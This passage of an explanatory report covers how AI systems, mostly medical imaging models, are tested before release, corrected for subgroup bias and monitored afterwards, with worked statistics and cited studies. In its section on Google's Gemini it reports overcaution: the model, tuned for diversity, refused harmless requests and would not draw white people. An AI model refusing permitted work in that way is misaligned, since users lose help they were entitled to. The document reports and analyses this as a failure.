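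Leakage can also come from an input the model wouldn't have in use. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was taking drugs for it. For moles, the equivalent would be the pen marks a doctor draws around a suspicious one before removing it. Leaving out hard cases has a similar effect, so the practice should ask whether the supplier dropped photographs on which dermatologists disagreed.

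### New clinics, later dates and smaller groups

The next test uses photographs from clinics that supplied no training data, for the reasons the pneumonia models showed, and from dates after the training data ended. The practice's own photographs are the best test material it can get. *Performance of Commercial Dermatoscopic Systems That Incorporate Artificial Intelligence*, a review of melanoma tools, warns that outstanding results on ready-made image collections may not carry over to the clinic.

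The tester then breaks the results down by skin tone, age, body site and camera. Suppose the software is wrong on 50 of 1,000 photographs. Fifty of the photographs show dark skin, and the software is wrong on five of those. The error rate for dark skin is 10%, but the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 22%. A true rate outside that range would make this result unlikely. If the true rate were 3.3%, five or more errors in 50 would happen only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 21.8%, five or fewer would be equally rare. The software's error rate on dark skin could therefore be slightly lower than on other skin, or more than four times as high. With 50 errors in 500 photographs of dark skin, the interval would narrow to between 7.5% and 13%.

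Missed cancers need far more data, because what counts is the number of melanomas and not the number of photographs. To measure a detection rate of about 90% to within five percentage points, the practice needs this many melanomas:

*n* = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138

If 2% of the moles are melanomas, the test needs about 6,900 moles. If one patient in 20 has dark skin, an equally precise estimate for that group would take 138,000 moles, and more in practice because melanoma is less common in dark skin. Developers therefore add melanomas from hospital archives. This is a sensible way to measure the detection rate, but not the share of flagged moles that are melanomas, which depends on how common melanoma is at each clinic. Archives may not help much with dark skin either, since few public datasets represent all skin types, according to *Artificial intelligence and skin cancer*.

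Checking many groups raises the risk of a false alarm about bias. If the software treats everyone equally and the practice tests 20 independent groups at the usual 5% significance level, the chance that at least one looks significantly different is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A bad result in one small group is a reason to collect more photographs of that group before drawing a conclusion.

Published evidence on medical products rarely allows these checks. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviews the public summaries for 691 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by July 2023. Of the summaries, 95.5% gave no demographic information, 91.3% reported no assessment of bias, and one reported results by skin tone. Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300. If 30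 of 300 people had the disease and the device found 27, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from 73% to 98%. Manufacturers may have done tests that the summaries leave out. The share of summaries reporting a bias assessment rose from 2.5% before 2021 to 19.3% afterwards.

### Rare situations

Failures on rare cases hardly change the software's average score, so the practice has to find or create such cases. It could photograph moles under fingernails, beside tattoos and through thick hair, and include a few pictures with no mole in them. It could also photograph one mole five times and check that the answer stays the same. Young, Fernandez and colleagues found weaknesses of this general kind in models that read skin images (*Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, 2021).

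Some failures are serious enough that the practice wants to see none, such as attaching a result to the wrong patient. If it runs 3,000 trials without one, the highest true rate *p* still reasonably compatible with that record satisfies:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

The rule of three, which also applies to deaths in self-driving cars, divides three by the number of clean trials and here gives an upper limit of about 0.1%. At 20,000 photographs a year, up to 20 patients could get somebody else's result. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean trials, so for faults like this, a design that makes the mix-up impossible is more useful than further testing.

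### Choosing the threshold by cost

The practice can now choose a threshold. With *b* for the base rate, *c* for the share of melanomas caught and *f* for the share of harmless moles wrongly flagged, the expected cost per mole is:

cost = (cost of a miss) × *b* × (1 − *c*) + (cost of a false alarm) × (1 − *b*) × *f*

Suppose the doctors judge one missed melanoma to be as bad as 100 unnecessary referrals. The low threshold catches 98% of melanomas and flags 40% of harmless moles, the middle one catches 92% and flags 16%, and the high one catches 80% and flags 6%. The cost per 10,000 moles, counted in unnecessary referrals, is then:

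| Base rate | Low threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4,080 | 1,992 | 1,597 | High |
| 2% | 4,320 | 3,168 | 4,588 | Middle |
| 10% | 5,600 | 9,440 | 20,540 | Low |

The middle threshold suits this practice, where the base rate is 2%. A phone app that healthy people use out of curiosity might have a base rate of 0.5% and do better with the high threshold, and a specialist clinic with a base rate of 10% should use the low one. In reality, *c* and *f* would change too, because specialists see moles that are harder to diagnose.

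The answer also depends on the figure of 100, which is a moral and medical judgement that no test can supply. If the doctors thought a miss was 300 times as bad as a false alarm, the errors at this practice would be as bad as 5,120 false alarms with the low threshold and 6,368 with the middle one, so the low threshold would be better. A supplier that fixes the threshold in its software makes that judgement for every buyer.

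### Running silently, then starting small

In a silent trial, the software processes data from real patients as they arrive, but nobody treating them sees its output. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model they had built to read ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predict which children will need surgery. On a random fifth of the original data, its AUC was 0.90. In a silent trial at their own institution from August to December 2020, its AUC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, and the model flagged every kidney as obstructed.

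The new patients were younger and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, so the researchers first gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney, but this barely helped. The main problem was the file format, since the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85, and after retraining, the model scored about 0.91 in a second silent trial. But even with the format corrected, the old threshold correctly cleared only about 30% of healthy kidneys in the first silent trial, compared with 69% in the original test.

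The same study illustrates how subgroup results can mislead. The final model caught all the obstructed kidneys in girls, and the researchers give an interval of 100% to 100%. There were only six such kidneys, and an exact calculation gives 54% to 100%. (Methods that work by resampling the data produce an interval with no width whenever every case is a success.)

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025, but no formal guidelines for running them. Most trials reported measures such as AUC, but far fewer described checking the model's outputs against what was wrong with the patients at the site. To avoid that gap, the practice should have a dermatologist examine every mole during the trial, including those the software would have cleared.

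A silent trial can't show how staff will react to the software, so the last step is a small release that the practice can reverse. For the first 1,000 patients, nurses could see the result while a dermatologist still checked everyone. About 20 of those patients would have melanoma, and at the middle threshold the software should miss one or two. The practice might agree to stop if it missed five. If the software performed as the supplier promised, that would happen only about 2% of the time. But if the true miss rate were 25%, three times what the supplier promised, the rule would stop the release only 59% of the time. A small release limits the harm from a fault more reliably than it detects one, so the practice will have to keep monitoring afterwards.

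### What changes when the system writes text

Suppose the practice also wants a language model to write a letter explaining each result. A mole classifier has two possible answers, but a letter can be right or wrong in many ways, so somebody has to define what counts as a failure, such as a wrong date, false reassurance or invented advice. Reading thousands of letters takes too long, so developers often have a second language model grade them.

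The grader makes mistakes as well. If *q* is the true share of bad letters, *c* the share of those the grader catches and *f* the share of good letters it wrongly fails, then:

measured failure rate = *q* × *c* + (1 − *q*) × *f*

If the model flags 80% of bad letters (*c*) and 5% of good ones (*f*), a system with 2% bad letters appears to have 6.5%, and one with 10% appears to have 12.5%. The second system's actual rate is five times the first's, but its apparent rate is only about twice as high. To estimate *c* and *f*, a doctor has to grade a sample of the same letters without seeing the model's grades, and the sample must include enough bad letters.

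Published test questions may have been in the model's training text, which is another form of leakage. A model that has memorised 30% of the questions and gets 70% of the others right scores 79%. Writing new test cases and keeping them private can avoid this.

Each case also needs several runs, ideally with small changes of wording, as in the consistency tests on easy questions. But ten letters for each of 100 patients are less informative than one letter for each of 1,000 patients. If the model fails on the same patients every time, the effective sample size is still 100.

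A system's score can stay steady while its output changes. Bajaj cites a study by Pandey of a system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the variety of its output fell by a factor of 6.5. The evidence is thin, but the fault is easy to imagine. For example, a system that writes letters to patients might start sending them all nearly the same safe paragraph, which could pass a check for false statements but be useless.

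### Do documents and audits find faults?

Model cards are short documents that describe what a model is for, how its developers tested it and how it performs for different groups. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed them in 2019, and they are now common. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers usually filled in the section on training but were much less likely to fill in the sections on limitations and evaluation, which a buyer needs most. Kapoor and Narayanan say that model cards don't address leakage, and propose a form with 21 questions in which researchers must argue that their results are free of it.

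NIST, the US standards institute, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It has four parts, called govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation using it would name someone responsible for the software, describe the software's use and possible harms, run the tests, and decide what to do about the results. The framework is a useful checklist, but it sets no pass mark. There is also little public evidence on whether organisations that follow it release fewer faulty systems.

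Outside audits are better documented, mainly because New York City made them compulsory. Local Law 144, which the city's consumer and worker protection agency (DCWP) began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor reports each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by the highest group's. The federal four-fifths guideline sets a threshold of 0.8 for this ratio, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. A tool with a ratio of 0.3 would therefore comply, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

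Few employers have published an audit. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for well over a year and found 116, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) explains that the others hadn't necessarily broken the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide that it doesn't cover their software, for example because a recruiter gives other criteria at least as much weight as the software's output.

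Gerchick and colleagues found a warning sign, at least one ratio below 0.8, in 53% of the audits. Wright's team had earlier found that 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible, although the second sounds much more reassuring. Wright's 13 reports contained about 30 ratios each, and if 4% of ratios were low at random, 71% of reports would include at least one low ratio. Some of the low ratios are probably chance results in small groups.

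High ratios are hard to trust as well. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. An employer may rely on data pooled from other companies, so its published audit may include little or no data from its own hiring. Some auditors used invented test data, and at least one generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, which would make almost any tool look fair.

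The city was slow to notice such problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller reviewed the law's enforcement and called it ineffective. The agency had looked at 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among them. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The agency has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it now has more money and staff and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement. An audit requirement can expose faults, but New York's experience suggests that it needs a public register, a standard method and officials who review the results.

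### How much evidence is enough?

Tests before release cover only the version tested and the conditions that the testers thought to include. Accuracy also does not establish that a medical system benefits patients, since even a perfect mole classifier would do little good if patients had to wait a year to see a dermatologist.

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulators should demand proof of benefit. Most AI devices reach the American market by showing "substantial equivalence" to an existing product, which may itself have had little clinical testing. Of the 1,357 devices authorised by December 2025, the researchers linked 34 to registered trials and three to a trial that measured outcomes such as death or serious illness. They found the registrations through links on the FDA's pages, so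 they probably missed some trials, but a moderate undercount wouldn't change the result much.

The main arguments against requiring such trials for every system are cost and delay. *AI as an intervention* says developers should aim at patient outcomes, but it acknowledges that randomised trials are expensive and recommends silent trials as an earlier step. A large trial can take years, during which patients go without a useful tool and the supplier may replace the model. The existing trials look encouraging. In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han and colleagues found 86 trials, of which 81% reported positive primary results, although researchers are more likely to publish successes than failures.

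Silent trials are a reasonable minimum for medical software, since they cost far less than a randomised trial and one would have made the kidney model's failure obvious within weeks. Melissa McCradden, who leads an international project on such trials, wants them to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. Proof of better outcomes seems worth demanding when software replaces a specialist's judgement, as the mole classifier does for every patient it sends home. At 20 melanomas per 1,000 patients, one practice would have too few cases to supply that proof, so a health service would have to run the trial across many practices.

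## Which fixes reduce failures, and what do they cost?

When a test shows that a system fails for some group or in some condition, its developer can collect better data, train the model differently, change how the system uses the model's output, or withdraw the system. Most of these methods reduce failures on data similar to the developer's own. Chest X-ray models allow one of the most thorough checks of whether the improvement holds on other data, because researchers can correct a model using one hospital's images and then test it on images from several others.

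### Which patients do X-ray models miss?

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on each of three public collections of chest X-rays and on all three combined. They measured how often a model reported "no finding" for a patient who had a disease. In the Boston collection, this happened more often to women, black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and people on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. The same groups had fewer false alarms, so the models were biased towards labelling them healthy, rather than just less accurate for them overall. In the NIH collection, by contrast, the models missed disease most often in men and patients over 80, though there were few test images of the oldest patients.

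Poor labels make these gaps hard to interpret. Software produced the labels from radiologists' reports, and *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) cites checks in which the "no finding" labels scored only 54% and 77% on the F1 measure against radiologists' labels. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) argues that researchers can't use such data to separate a model's bias from the dataset's. A radiologist who reread a sample of the reports for the fairness paper found no significant difference in label quality between sexes or ethnic groups, so poor labels don't obviously explain the gaps.

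Another possible cause is that models can detect a patient's race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists generally consider impossible, and got AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55. One-ninth of the image was usually almost as good as the whole, so cropping won't remove the information. A model that can detect race may use it as a shortcut, but being able to detect it doesn't prove that the model does so.

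In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in CheXzero, a newer kind of model that learned from X-rays and their written reports without any disease labels. On 666 X-rays, it detected three conditions about as accurately as three radiologists, or more accurately, but it had larger gaps in missed diagnoses between demographic groups than they did. The radiologists read the same images, which suggests that the images themselves don't make gaps of that size unavoidable.

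### Collecting the missing cases

If a model was trained on too few patients of some kind, the obvious remedy is to collect data from more of them. *Hybrid Vision Transformer-GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) reports that Seyyed-Kalantari's team found that training on the three collections together halved the gaps between patient groups in the share of true cases caught. But the 2021 study still found that disease was missed more often in women and young patients in the combined collection of 707,626 images. Merging collections can also create the shortcut that ruined many COVID-19 models, unless every hospital supplies images of both sick and healthy patients.

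According to *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026), collecting the same number of images from each group isn't always best, because one group may need more than another to reach the same accuracy. The cost of collecting images rises quickly for rare groups, whether the images are for training or testing.

Some developers generate artificial X-rays instead. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* describes training on 565,000 synthetic images and 66,000 real ones. Generating images is much cheaper than finding patients, but if a generator is trained on only a few real images of a rare group, it can't be relied on to produce forms of disease missing from those images.

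The safest choice is to train a model on data from the place where it will be used. Haoran Zhang, who worked on several of these studies, advises hospitals to train models on their own data when they have enough of it, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*. Small hospitals often don't have enough data.

### Training for the worst-off group

Developers who can't get more data can give more weight in training to the rare examples they already have. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds benchmark to test this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto pictures of water or land, usually matching the bird to its habitat. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. A model could get all 56 wrong by relying on the background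 and still be right on 98.8% of the pictures. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it does little to correct these errors.

Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a number that is larger for smaller groups. To give the four combinations of bird and background equal influence, each of the 56 pictures in the smallest group must count about 21 times as much as it does in the ordinary average (4,795 / (4 × 56)).

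Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, adjusts the weights during training. It looks for the model that does best on whichever group it does worst on:

min over θ of [ max over *g* of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼P_g ℓ(θ; *x*, *y*) ]

Here θ is the model's internal numbers, P_g is the distribution of examples in group *g*, ℓ is the loss on picture *x* with label *y*, and E is the average over the group. At each step, the training software raises the weight of groups with a high loss, then adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss. Pictures of waterbirds on land therefore get more weight until the model classifies them about as well as the rest.

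| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO, usual settings | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty on large internal numbers | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

The last two versions limit how closely the network can fit its training data. Without such a limit, a large network can memorise all 56 awkward pictures. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, and group DRO has nothing to correct. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, group DRO with the usual settings didn't help.

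The method lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds by between 0.7 and 4.1 points. It also requires someone to label the group of every training example, which means knowing in advance which groups matter. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared several correction methods and found that they nearly always improved accuracy averaged across groups, but by widely varying amounts.

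The gains can shrink when the small group looks different in testing than it did in training. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, trained models to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where blond men are the rare group. When the blond men in training wore no glasses and those in the test all did, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the standard test. Their own method alters the model's internal description of each picture in the most harmful direction during training, with larger changes for smaller groups. Its worst-group accuracy was 72.1%, compared with 90.4% on the standard test, a smaller but still large drop.

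They also found that the standard version of the Waterbirds benchmark labels three landbird species as waterbirds. This error made Group DRO seem to do better when the test birds were of a different kind from the training birds. With the labels corrected, its worst-group accuracy was 94.1% on the standard test and 91.7% on the unfamiliar birds.

### Do corrections carry over to another hospital?

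In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on images from Boston. They trained some in the ordinary way and others with resampling, group DRO or adversarial training. In adversarial training, a second network predicts the patient's group from the first network's internal numbers, and the first network is trained to make that prediction difficult.

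On new images from Boston, the share of enlarged hearts that ordinary models missed differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Group DRO and adversarial training could close this gap while keeping overall AUC similar.

The researchers then tested the models on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness carried over less reliably. In five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, smaller gaps in Boston were only weakly associated with smaller gaps elsewhere.

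Moving a model to a new hospital can raise its error rate more for one group than for another. One ordinary model, trained on images from Stanford, wrongly cleared sick men and women at almost the same rate on Stanford images. On the Boston images, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. Correcting for the gap at Stanford could not have prevented this, because the two rates were already almost equal there.

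Yang and colleagues found that choosing models whose internal numbers contained the least information about a patient's group led to smaller gaps outside Boston, on average, than choosing models with the smallest gap in Boston. Adversarial training therefore did best among the methods. However, when predicting "no finding", models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration, so the same score was less likely to represent the same risk in different groups.

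A 2026 study disputes the idea that models should contain as little demographic information as possible. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness*, point out that if a model's internal numbers have the same distribution in two groups, it must flag the same share of each. When the disease is more common in one group, this forces errors:

*e*₁ + *e*₂ ≥ |*b*₁ − *b*₂|

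Here *e* is a group's error rate and *b* is its base rate. If 30% of one group and 10% of the other have the disease, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points, however good the images are.

In one set of Dutch census data, removing the information raised the gap in error rates from 5 to 31 points. The chest X-ray results were better than the theory might suggest. For fluid in the lungs, the gap between men and women fell from 10 points to 5, and to 2 when the researchers removed information about sex only among patients with the same diagnosis. But the removal was incomplete, because another model could still guess the patient's sex with an AUC of about 0.6. The gap in calibration also rose, from 1 point to 10 with the first method and 7 with the second. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier successes also came from removing only part of the information.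 If so, Yang's advice to prefer models that reveal less can be right even if complete removal is not a sensible goal.

A fix can also narrow the gap between groups in one error rate while widening it in another. In *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, a July 2026 study of pneumonia detection, balanced sampling and adversarial training together reduced the excess of false alarms among women. They also raised the share of pneumonia cases caught, but more for men than for women, so the gap in detection widened.

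### Should each group have its own threshold?

A developer can set a different threshold for each group without changing the model. Suppose an X-ray model catches 85% of sick men and 75% of sick women. Lowering the threshold for women might let it catch 85% of sick women too, but also raise false alarms from 10% to 18% of healthy women. Among 1,000 women, 100 of them sick, the model would catch ten more sick women and wrongly flag 72 more healthy ones.

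The ethical dispute depends partly on whether a score represents the same risk in each group. If a score of 40 represents a 20% risk for a man and a 30% risk for a woman, a single threshold treats people with equal risks differently, and separate thresholds can correct this. If 40 represents the same risk for both, separate thresholds create the unequal treatment that Corbett-Davies and Goel objected to. A hospital should therefore check calibration in each group before choosing between single and separate thresholds.

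Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues raise practical objections to setting a separate threshold for each group. Self-reported race has unclear boundaries, and small groups have too few cases to set a threshold accurately. A hospital would also need 180 thresholds to cover every combination of the two sexes, five age bands, six racial categories and three insurance types in their Boston data. Sometimes no pair of thresholds equalises both kinds of error, and the only way to equalise them is to deliberately make the model worse for one group.

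American law forbids separate cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests, but medicine has no equally simple rule. A 2024 federal regulation required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex or age and to reduce the risk of discrimination, but it did not ban such tools outright. Doctors have also grown wary of adjusting for race. In 2021 a task force of American kidney specialists recommended dropping race from the standard estimate of kidney function. Adjusting for race had made black patients' kidneys appear healthier, which could delay their treatment.

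### When the system declines to answer

A system can also abstain, passing cases to a person when the model's confidence is below a threshold. Lowering coverage, the share of cases the system answers, usually lowers the error rate on those cases, but Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that it can fail to do so for the group with the highest error rate.

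In an invented example, a model reads X-rays from 900 patients in a large group and 100 in a small one:

| Coverage | Error rate, everyone | Error rate, large group | Error rate, small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.5% | 5.0% | 40% |
| 70% | 4.6% | 1.1% | 50% |
| 40% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 60% |

Abstaining helps only if wrong answers tend to have low confidence. A model that relies on a shortcut can be highly confident and wrong about patients for whom the shortcut fails, so abstention keeps these errors while removing correct low-confidence answers. For example, a model that relies on chest tubes to detect fluid around the lungs may report with high confidence that untreated patients, who have no chest tube, have no fluid.

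Jones and colleagues tested abstention on five datasets. On CelebA, accuracy on the worst group fell as the model abstained more. On Waterbirds, online comments and the chest-tube X-rays, it sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell. On a language task, halving the share of examples the model answered raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, which widened the gap between them from 12 to 20 percentage points.

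Training with group DRO first removed much of this problem. Those models began with similar accuracy in every group, and abstaining then improved accuracy in all of them. Abstention also burdens the people it refers elsewhere, such as the Thai patients whose eye photographs Google's system rejected. A buyer should therefore ask for each group's coverage as well as its error rate.

### Removing a label, adding a rule

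Companies often need to stop an offensive error within hours, and a crude fix such as blocking a label is quick. In 2015 Google Photos labelled pictures of two black people as gorillas. Google apologised and removed the label. Wired reported in 2018 that the app still returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", and The New York Times found in 2023 that it still couldn't find gorillas. The fix prevented that insult and removed a minor function, but it didn't make the model better at recognising people.

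A correction applied too widely can cause new failures, as happened with Google's Gemini. Earlier image generators had often shown only white people when a user asked for a doctor or a footballer, so Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reports that in February 2024 users found Gemini producing black Nazi soldiers and black Vikings, and apparently refusing to draw white people. Three weeks after launch, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, as Raghavan announced for the company in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024).

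Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes two causes from that statement. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Showing a range of people is a sensible default for "a doctor" but wrong for a German soldier in 1943. A test set containing both kinds of request would probably have exposed the fault. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised better evaluations and launch procedures in a note to staff, according to Michigan Public (2024). Google took about six months to start restoring pictures of people.

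### Taking the system out of use

Twitter used a model to choose which part of a large picture to show in a preview. In 2020 users posted examples in which it seemed to prefer white faces, including one where it showed Mitch McConnell and cropped out Barack Obama (WHYY's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern*). Twitter replied in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* that its tests had shown no racial or gender bias. Twitter ran 200 comparisons for each pair of groups, which leaves a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the tests could easily have missed a small preference.

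A larger analysis found that Twitter's photo-cropping tool favoured white people. The blog exde601e (2021) quotes Twitter's figures, which show a difference from equal treatment of 4% in favour of white people overall, 7% among women and 2% among men. The blogger thought these differences insignificant, but Twitter had little reason to keep even a slightly biased tool when it could show the whole photograph. In 2021 it began showing uncropped photographs on phones, having concluded that people should decide how to crop their own.

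Withdrawing the tool did little harm because it had provided so little benefit. Removing AI from breast screening would be far more harmful because it has helped radiologists find more cancers, so a performance gap between groups there is a stronger reason to repair the system than to remove it.

### Which fixes have reduced failures in use?

The table ranks the general methods by how directly anyone has shown that they reduce failures outside the developer's own data:

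| Fix | Strongest evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a system or function | Live products: the function can't fail while it is off | Everything useful it did |
| Matching data to the place of use | A silent trial on current patients, and tests at outside hospitals | Collecting and labelling data at each site |
| Abstention | Clinics have used it, but nobody has isolated the errors it prevents | Delays for the people it refers, and possibly wider gaps |
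| Reweighting, group DRO and removing demographic information | Benchmarks and archived X-rays | Group labels, some accuracy and worse calibration |
| Separate thresholds for groups | Calculations on archived data | More false alarms for some people, and legal risk |

Withdrawing a system ranks first only because its effect is certain, and the replacement can also have faults. Matching the training data to the data seen in use ranks second, mainly because the kidney model became accurate on current patients after its developers corrected the image format and retrained it. This was a silent trial, in which predictions did not affect care, so it showed that the model made fewer wrong predictions but could not show whether fewer patients would be harmed.

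Some fixes for particular kinds of system, such as retrieval, tight permissions for agents and narrower operating domains for self-driving cars, have more direct evidence than the methods in the lower half of the table.

The training methods rank low more because evidence is missing than because they have been shown to fail. Yang's team measured them on archived images, and no doctor acted on the results. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a July 2026 review, notes that training for fairness can reduce gaps on chest X-rays but still needs testing in everyday hospital work. Until such tests are done, a hospital that buys a "debiased" model should measure missed diagnoses in each group of its own patients, as it would for any other model.

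## How are failures found after release, and what do incident records show?

A hospital that has tested and corrected a model still doesn't know how the model will behave next year, when the hospital has new software and different patients. The hospital can find out by monitoring the system, because it holds the logs. Outsiders depend on what companies disclose, what regulators make them report and what journalists discover.

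### What can a hospital monitor?

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' records for the doctor on duty. The hospital can track the inputs, such as the length of the records and the patients' ages, and the outputs, such as how often a summary mentions an allergy. It can count complaints and overrides (summaries that doctors rewrite). It can also track outcomes, such as whether patients received drugs they were allergic to, though these may take months to appear.

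All of these signals can be misleading. If doctors rewrite fewer summaries, the model may have improved, or the doctors may have stopped reading carefully. People complain only if they know that something went wrong. Outcome data can be incomplete, because a patient whom a screening model clears usually gets no further test, so a missed disease may take years to surface. A useful warning model can also seem less accurate than it is, because if a doctor acts on a sepsis alert and prevents the sepsis, the alert looks false.

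A change in the inputs, often called drift, is easy to detect but doesn't prove harm. Suppose the hospital compares two months with 50,000 patients each, and the average age has risen from 61.0 to 61.4. If ages have a standard deviation of 20 years, chance would produce a difference that large only about once in 600 comparisons, so a statistical test would detect drift. But a model that summarises records well when the average age is 61.0 will almost certainly do so when it is 61.4. By contrast, the change of image format that ruined the kidney model in its silent trial would have looked trivial to most people. Harm can also occur without any drift in the inputs. If doctors adopt a new safe dose for a drug, the records look the same, but a summary that calls the old dose normal is now wrong.

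### An alarm for a rising error rate

The most direct check is to have a doctor compare a random sample of summaries with the full records. Suppose a doctor checks 200 a week, and 5% had a significant error when the system was new. The expected number of errors is 10 a week, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3.1. Under a common rule, the hospital would sound the alarm at three standard deviations above the expected number, here 20 or more errors. It could also combine four weeks of checks and sound the alarm at 57 errors in 800.

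| True error rate | Chance of an alarm each week | Chance of an alarm each four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (no change) | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 7% | 7% | 46% |
| 10% | 53% | over 99% |

The weekly rule gives a false alarm about once in seven years and usually catches a doubling of the error rate within two weeks. It would take about 14 weeks on average to catch a smaller rise, to 7%, while the four-week rule would take about nine. Since the two rules suit different faults, a hospital can run both. An alarm is only a reason to investigate, because the cause may be a run of difficult patients or a stricter checker.

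### When the measurement itself breaks

Monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing. Suppose the hospital replaces the doctor with a second language model that grades the summaries. If both models have learned the same false claim about a drug, the grader will pass the error every time. A software update may also stop new summaries from reaching the grader while the screen still shows last month's reassuring figure.

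Bajaj uses the term "evaluation blindness" for cases where a system is failing but every measurement in use looks normal. Sometimes a suitable check exists but nobody has installed it. In other cases, the available signals can't reveal the fault. For example, one widely used program for training language models contained a one-line mistake that corrupted the calculations, yet the training loss kept falling normally. A contributor found the mistake only by comparing the code with another developer's specification.

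Of the 36 public incidents Bajaj could verify, 53% were silent, meaning they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The sample is small and, like Paul and Nandy's, leaves out failures that nobody noticed. Operators can test their monitoring by planting known errors and checking that they trigger an alert. They should also treat missing data as a fault rather than as a sign that no errors occurred.

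### Three public records

The AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and a tracker at MIT all collect incidents from many industries, but their totals count different things.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Actual harm (an incident) or plausible future harm (a hazard) | Whatever the AI Incident Database has accepted |
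| How entries arrive | Submissions and editors' research, mostly from news | Automatic search of news | Copied from the AI Incident Database |
| Who classifies them | Mainly human editors | Language models | A language model |
| Latest total | Incident numbers up to 1,618 in August 2026 | About 19,660 on 5 December 2026 | 1,600 |

Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Near harm counts if something outside the system prevented the damage. An event qualifies if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually doesn't if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down.

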